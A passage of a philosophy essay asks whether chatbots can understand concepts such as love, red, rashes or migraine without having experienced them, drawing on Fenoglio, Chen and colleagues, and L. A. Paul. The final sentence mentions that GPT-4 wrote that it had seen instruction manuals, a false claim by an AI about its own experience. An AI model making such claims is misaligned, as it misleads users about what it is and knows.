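Fenoglio seems right about responsibility. A dermatologist who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, but a chatbot has no licence, so the hospital has to answer for its advice. But being answerable for what one says is not obviously the same as understanding it. Nobody sanctions a three-year-old for calling a cow a dog, and she can understand a good deal about dogs. A defender could say that adults treat the child as someone who will one day be answerable, but a child with a fatal illness, whom nobody expects to grow up, understands dogs just as well. Fenoglio himself treats the question of whether language models understand as secondary, so his account is more useful for deciding who is to blame for an answer than for testing whether a machine understands a concept.

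The objection from a shared way of life is also stronger for some concepts than for others. There would be no promises if people did not hold each other to them, but a rash would itch regardless. Someone who had never been bound by a promise, and could not be, might recognise promises and predict who will be angry when one is broken. Arguably, they would still be missing something about PROMISE, but it is much harder to see what they would be missing about RASH.

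### Would the mother change her mind?

The two sides may disagree about whether experience is part of understanding or whether it is the only way to get it. The mother who tells her daughter "You don't know what love is" could be making either claim.

Suppose the daughter reads hundreds of novels and becomes better than her mother at predicting which of their friends will forgive each other and what they will regret, and at telling when they are fooling themselves. If the mother then admits that the girl knows what love is, she had thought of experience as a route to understanding, and her daughter found a different one. If she says the girl still doesn't know because she has never felt it, she thinks the feeling is part of understanding love, and no amount of insight into other people will change her mind.

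Experiments can tell us a lot about experience as a way of gaining understanding. They show that people born blind can learn how colour works from language, though it is a less reliable way for them to learn the colours of particular animals. Experiments cannot refute the claim that experience is part of understanding, because a machine could get a perfect score and still feel nothing. But anyone who makes that claim about the concept RED has to accept that people born blind never fully understand it. They can soften this by treating understanding as a matter of degree, so that blind people understand RED well and sighted people understand it slightly better, but then a machine that has never seen red could also understand it well.

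An experience can help someone understand a concept without being necessary for understanding it. Chen and colleagues describe someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then sees a picture of the two to scale, like a bowling ball beside a peppercorn. They suggest that the picture may give the person a deeper understanding, or perhaps a different kind that a being without consciousness could not have. But the person could get much of what the picture adds in other ways. The figure is for volume, and its cube root is about 109, so about 109 Earths would fit side by side across the Sun. A blind person could learn the same thing by holding the bowling ball in one hand and the peppercorn in the other.

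Some experiences may be harder to replace. In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that a person cannot know in advance what it will be like for her to have a child, and so cannot make the choice by imagining how it will turn out. If Paul is right, childless people cannot learn everything about parenthood from books. But they still understand what a parent is. A childless judge can decide a custody case, and a childless teacher can tell a worried parent from an angry one.

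The childless person does not know what having a child would be like for her, and this matters to her because she will have to live with her choice. A chatbot that she asks for advice cannot tell her, and neither can her friends with children, who know only what it was like for them.

A patient could tell a chatbot that it has no idea what a migraine is like. She could say the same to many good neurologists, who have never had one but can still tell whether hers is dangerous. Neurologists have at least had other pains to compare it with, whereas nobody has good evidence that a chatbot has had any. The chatbot can still ask where the pain is, whether light makes it worse and whether it came on suddenly. But it should not tell her that it knows how she feels, just as GPT-4 should not have written that it had seen instruction manuals.
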